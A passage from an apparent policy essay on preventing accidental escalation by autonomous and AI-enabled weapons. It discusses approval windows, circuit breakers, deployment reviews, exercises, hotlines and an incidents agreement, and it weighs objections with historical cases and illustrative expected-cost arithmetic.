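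The last entry is uncertain because a five-second window could mean either that the weapon fires after five seconds unless someone stops it, or that it waits until someone approves. ARI seems to intend the second, since it wants approval to be the legal default, and a statute would have to be explicit about this.

Five seconds is also a weak minimum for avoiding escalation. It may be enough to notice that a symbol on a screen looks wrong, but not to learn that a neutral country has rerouted its flights. ARI's research on timing includes a study of how quickly drivers become aware of traffic around an automated car, an easier task than identifying an aircraft. The exemption for urgent defence is necessary, as the warship example shows, but it would probably cover the automatic mode against ballistic missiles in which Patriot fired on the F/A-18.

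All four proposals focus on getting a decision from a machine to a person, but they do not specify which person may decide to risk a war. A lieutenant's approval could satisfy most of their conditions, so a government would have to add its own tiers of approval. Oktenli's rule that a system must abort without approval would also need an exception for missile defence.

None of the four reports a test, but people have tried some of the underlying ideas. The best example of limits built into a weapon is Stuxnet, a malicious program aimed at Iran's nuclear centrifuges. It infected computers in some 150 countries, but its safeguards prevented collateral damage, according to CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026). NotPetya, a malicious program without such safeguards, caused about $10 billion in damage. The comparison is imperfect because NotPetya's makers may not have cared how far the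 damage spread. Still, Stuxnet shows that a limit on the type of target can hold even when a weapon spreads further than its makers intended.

The Patriot standby procedure of 2003 failed because nobody had to approve individual shots, which suggests that such checks should apply at the moment of firing.

### Pauses, reviews and exercises

Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too quickly. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* suggests an equivalent for AI-enabled forces. An "escalation metric" would combine measures such as the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the variety of weapons in use. Under an arms control treaty, every side would build in a mechanism that paused or scaled back offensive action if the metric rose too fast. Surveillance would continue during the pause so that commanders could see what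 was happening.

The Center acknowledges that nobody could impose such a pause on both sides of a war. It cites the successful international body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons as a precedent for cooperation. But inspectors who find a chemical plant clean can be fairly sure it will be clean the next day, whereas an army can change its software minutes after they leave. The losing side would have the strongest reason to do so. A shared circuit breaker for weapons therefore looks unlikely to work between enemies, and no armed forces are known to have one.

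A state can more easily build a pause into its own forces. For example, a rule that returned a battery to manual control after three launches with no confirmed target might have prevented some of Patriot's launches at false targets in 1991. The rule would be dangerous under heavy attack, because an enemy could send three decoys first. It therefore suits a crisis better than a war.

Nuclear planners have used pauses too. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* includes an instruction to warn the crews of retaliatory aircraft that commanders might recall them before they reached their targets. Ballistic missiles cannot be recalled. Winnefeld (2019), a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argues that a delayed response option would make everyone safer than a posture that presses a president to respond while under attack. The same reasoning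 favours recallable aircraft or drones over ballistic missiles when a government wants to threaten retaliation but is unsure who attacked it.

Before a system is deployed, reviewers could assess its escalation risk by asking what might happen politically if it failed and if it worked exactly as intended. American policy allows such a review but does not require it. For the warship, reviewers might ask which countries fly near its patrol area, whether any of the likely targets serve nuclear forces, and how the ship's automatic mode would react to a rival's drones. They would learn more by reviewing each deployment than by approving the weapon once, because a battery that is safe on a remote test range may be very dangerous beside an international airport.

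ARI's proposed certification would help because it would require developers to list the uses a system is unsuitable for as well as those it is fit for. An article from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, part of the US National Defense University, argues that constraints work better when they are built into software and daily procedures than when they are left to occasional outside reviews. That is true of enforcing constraints, but someone still has to choose them, and engineers cannot be expected to know which airfield a rival considers vital.

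Exercises can show political leaders what they have delegated. Feaver and Geers warn that without leaders' involvement, they and their officers will increasingly differ in how they understand military doctrine. Eisenhower tried to prevent this by asking the Pentagon to brief the commanders who held predelegated authority, so that they would all understand it the same way. A minister who took the captain's place in the warship example would quickly discover that nobody would phone about the missile, and might ask who had chosen the settings.

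Such exercises are cheap compared with new weapons, but they take up leaders' time, and a minister can send a deputy who will not be there in a real crisis. They can also frighten the other side. In November 1983 NATO's Able Archer exercise, which rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, alarmed some Soviet officials, although historians disagree about how alarmed they were.

### Hotlines and an incidents agreement

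A hotline can change what happens after the warship fires, though it cannot stop the ship from firing. Messages between Washington and Moscow took hours during the Cuban missile crisis, so the two governments set up a direct line in 1963. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship Liberty. President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the area were going to help the ship. Without the message, Soviet commanders might have mistaken a local rescue for the start of an American intervention.

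A hotline is useful only if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon. The caller also has to know what happened, so governments should include prompt reports from their own automated systems as part of the hotline.

Rules agreed in peacetime could prevent some incidents. In the 1960s American and Soviet ships and aircraft often harassed each other at sea. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required crews to keep clear of one another, signal their intentions and not simulate attacks. Officers from the two navies met regularly to discuss violations.

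In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz suggests an autonomous incidents agreement on the same model. States would share information about autonomous systems, particularly those deployed in the field, so that a rival would be more willing to believe that an accident was unintentional. The agreement could build on existing talks between the United States and China about incidents at sea. It remains a proposal, and Horowitz thinks the original agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly".

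A rival can see a ship pointing its guns but not how much autonomy a drone has. Horowitz accepts this, and expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime. States may also refuse to share information that would expose their capabilities or help a competitor improve its own systems. An agreement about visible behaviour would avoid much of this problem. For example, uncrewed vessels could stay two kilometres from crewed warships, and states could announce the areas in which their ships might fire automatically. Neither rule would require states to reveal software, and a navy could check compliance with radar. These rules would do little for cyber operations, where almost nothing is visible.

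### Objections to deciding in advance

**A tier scheme can sort decisions by visible signs instead of predicted consequences.** The difficulty of predicting a rival's reaction is a serious objection to sorting by consequences. Even Chinese intervention in Korea surprised Washington. Eisenhower's instructions distinguished the high seas from Soviet territory, which a commander could check on a map. A rival is also more likely to see a new threshold in something that has not happened before, so referring every first act of its kind upwards would catch some surprises, though not all.

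**An opponent can exploit the limits.** If a battery will not fire automatically at slow aircraft, an attacker can send slow aircraft. Feaver and Geers describe the same trade-off in nuclear planning, where revealing some information about predelegation strengthens deterrence but revealing too much helps an enemy defeat the system. A government could publish the principle, for example that its ships will always defend themselves against missiles, but keep the speeds and distances secret and change them often. A patient opponent will still learn something by probing, so this objection justifies some flexibility in the limits, but not removing them.

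**Approval becomes a formality.** A Just Security article warns that human oversight could become a "procedural formality" if operators defer to AI because they lack the skill or confidence to question it. Commanders can at least measure this. Suppose exercises suggest that 20 in every 1,000 requests to fire are wrong, but officers reject only one in 1,000. They are then catching at most 5% of the errors. Headquarters could test whether more time, different displays or an independent source of information raised that figure.

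Requiring more approvals may make the problem worse. Feaver describes a "paradox of control" in which tighter restrictions give subordinates more reason to find ways round them, and their superiors may not know they are doing so. If a captain needs permission for everything, the crew may start describing every aircraft as an imminent threat, because self-defence needs no permission. Requiring crews to refer fewer decisions upwards, and answering those quickly, would reduce this temptation.

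**Delay can lead to deaths.** Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, concede that human involvement may cause delay, but argue that it allows better judgement. Whether better judgement justifies the delay depends on the decision. In the earlier example, a successful attack on the ship counts as a loss of 10 units, and a wrongful shot at an aircraft counts as a loss of 205, which includes a 2% risk of war. The captain is 95% sure that the approaching aircraft is hostile, and a call to headquarters would take 90 seconds.

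Suppose the delay gives a hostile aircraft an extra 5% chance of hitting the ship. The expected cost of the call is

0.95 × 0.05 × 10 ≈ 0.5 units.

If headquarters can recognise half of all harmless aircraft, the call also avoids an expected loss of

0.05 × 0.5 × 205 ≈ 5 units.

The call is therefore worth about ten times what it costs. With the missile, 90 seconds would mean almost certain destruction, so the delay would cost about 9.5 units if the captain were equally sure, and the call would not be worth making even if it were just as informative. (All the figures are illustrative.)

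Calling headquarters for approval helps only if headquarters knows something the ship does not. The commander who approved the Vincennes's shot at Iran Air 655 relied on the cruiser's description of the aircraft. A call like that takes time and prevents almost no mistakes. A line to someone watching civilian air traffic might have saved the airliner.
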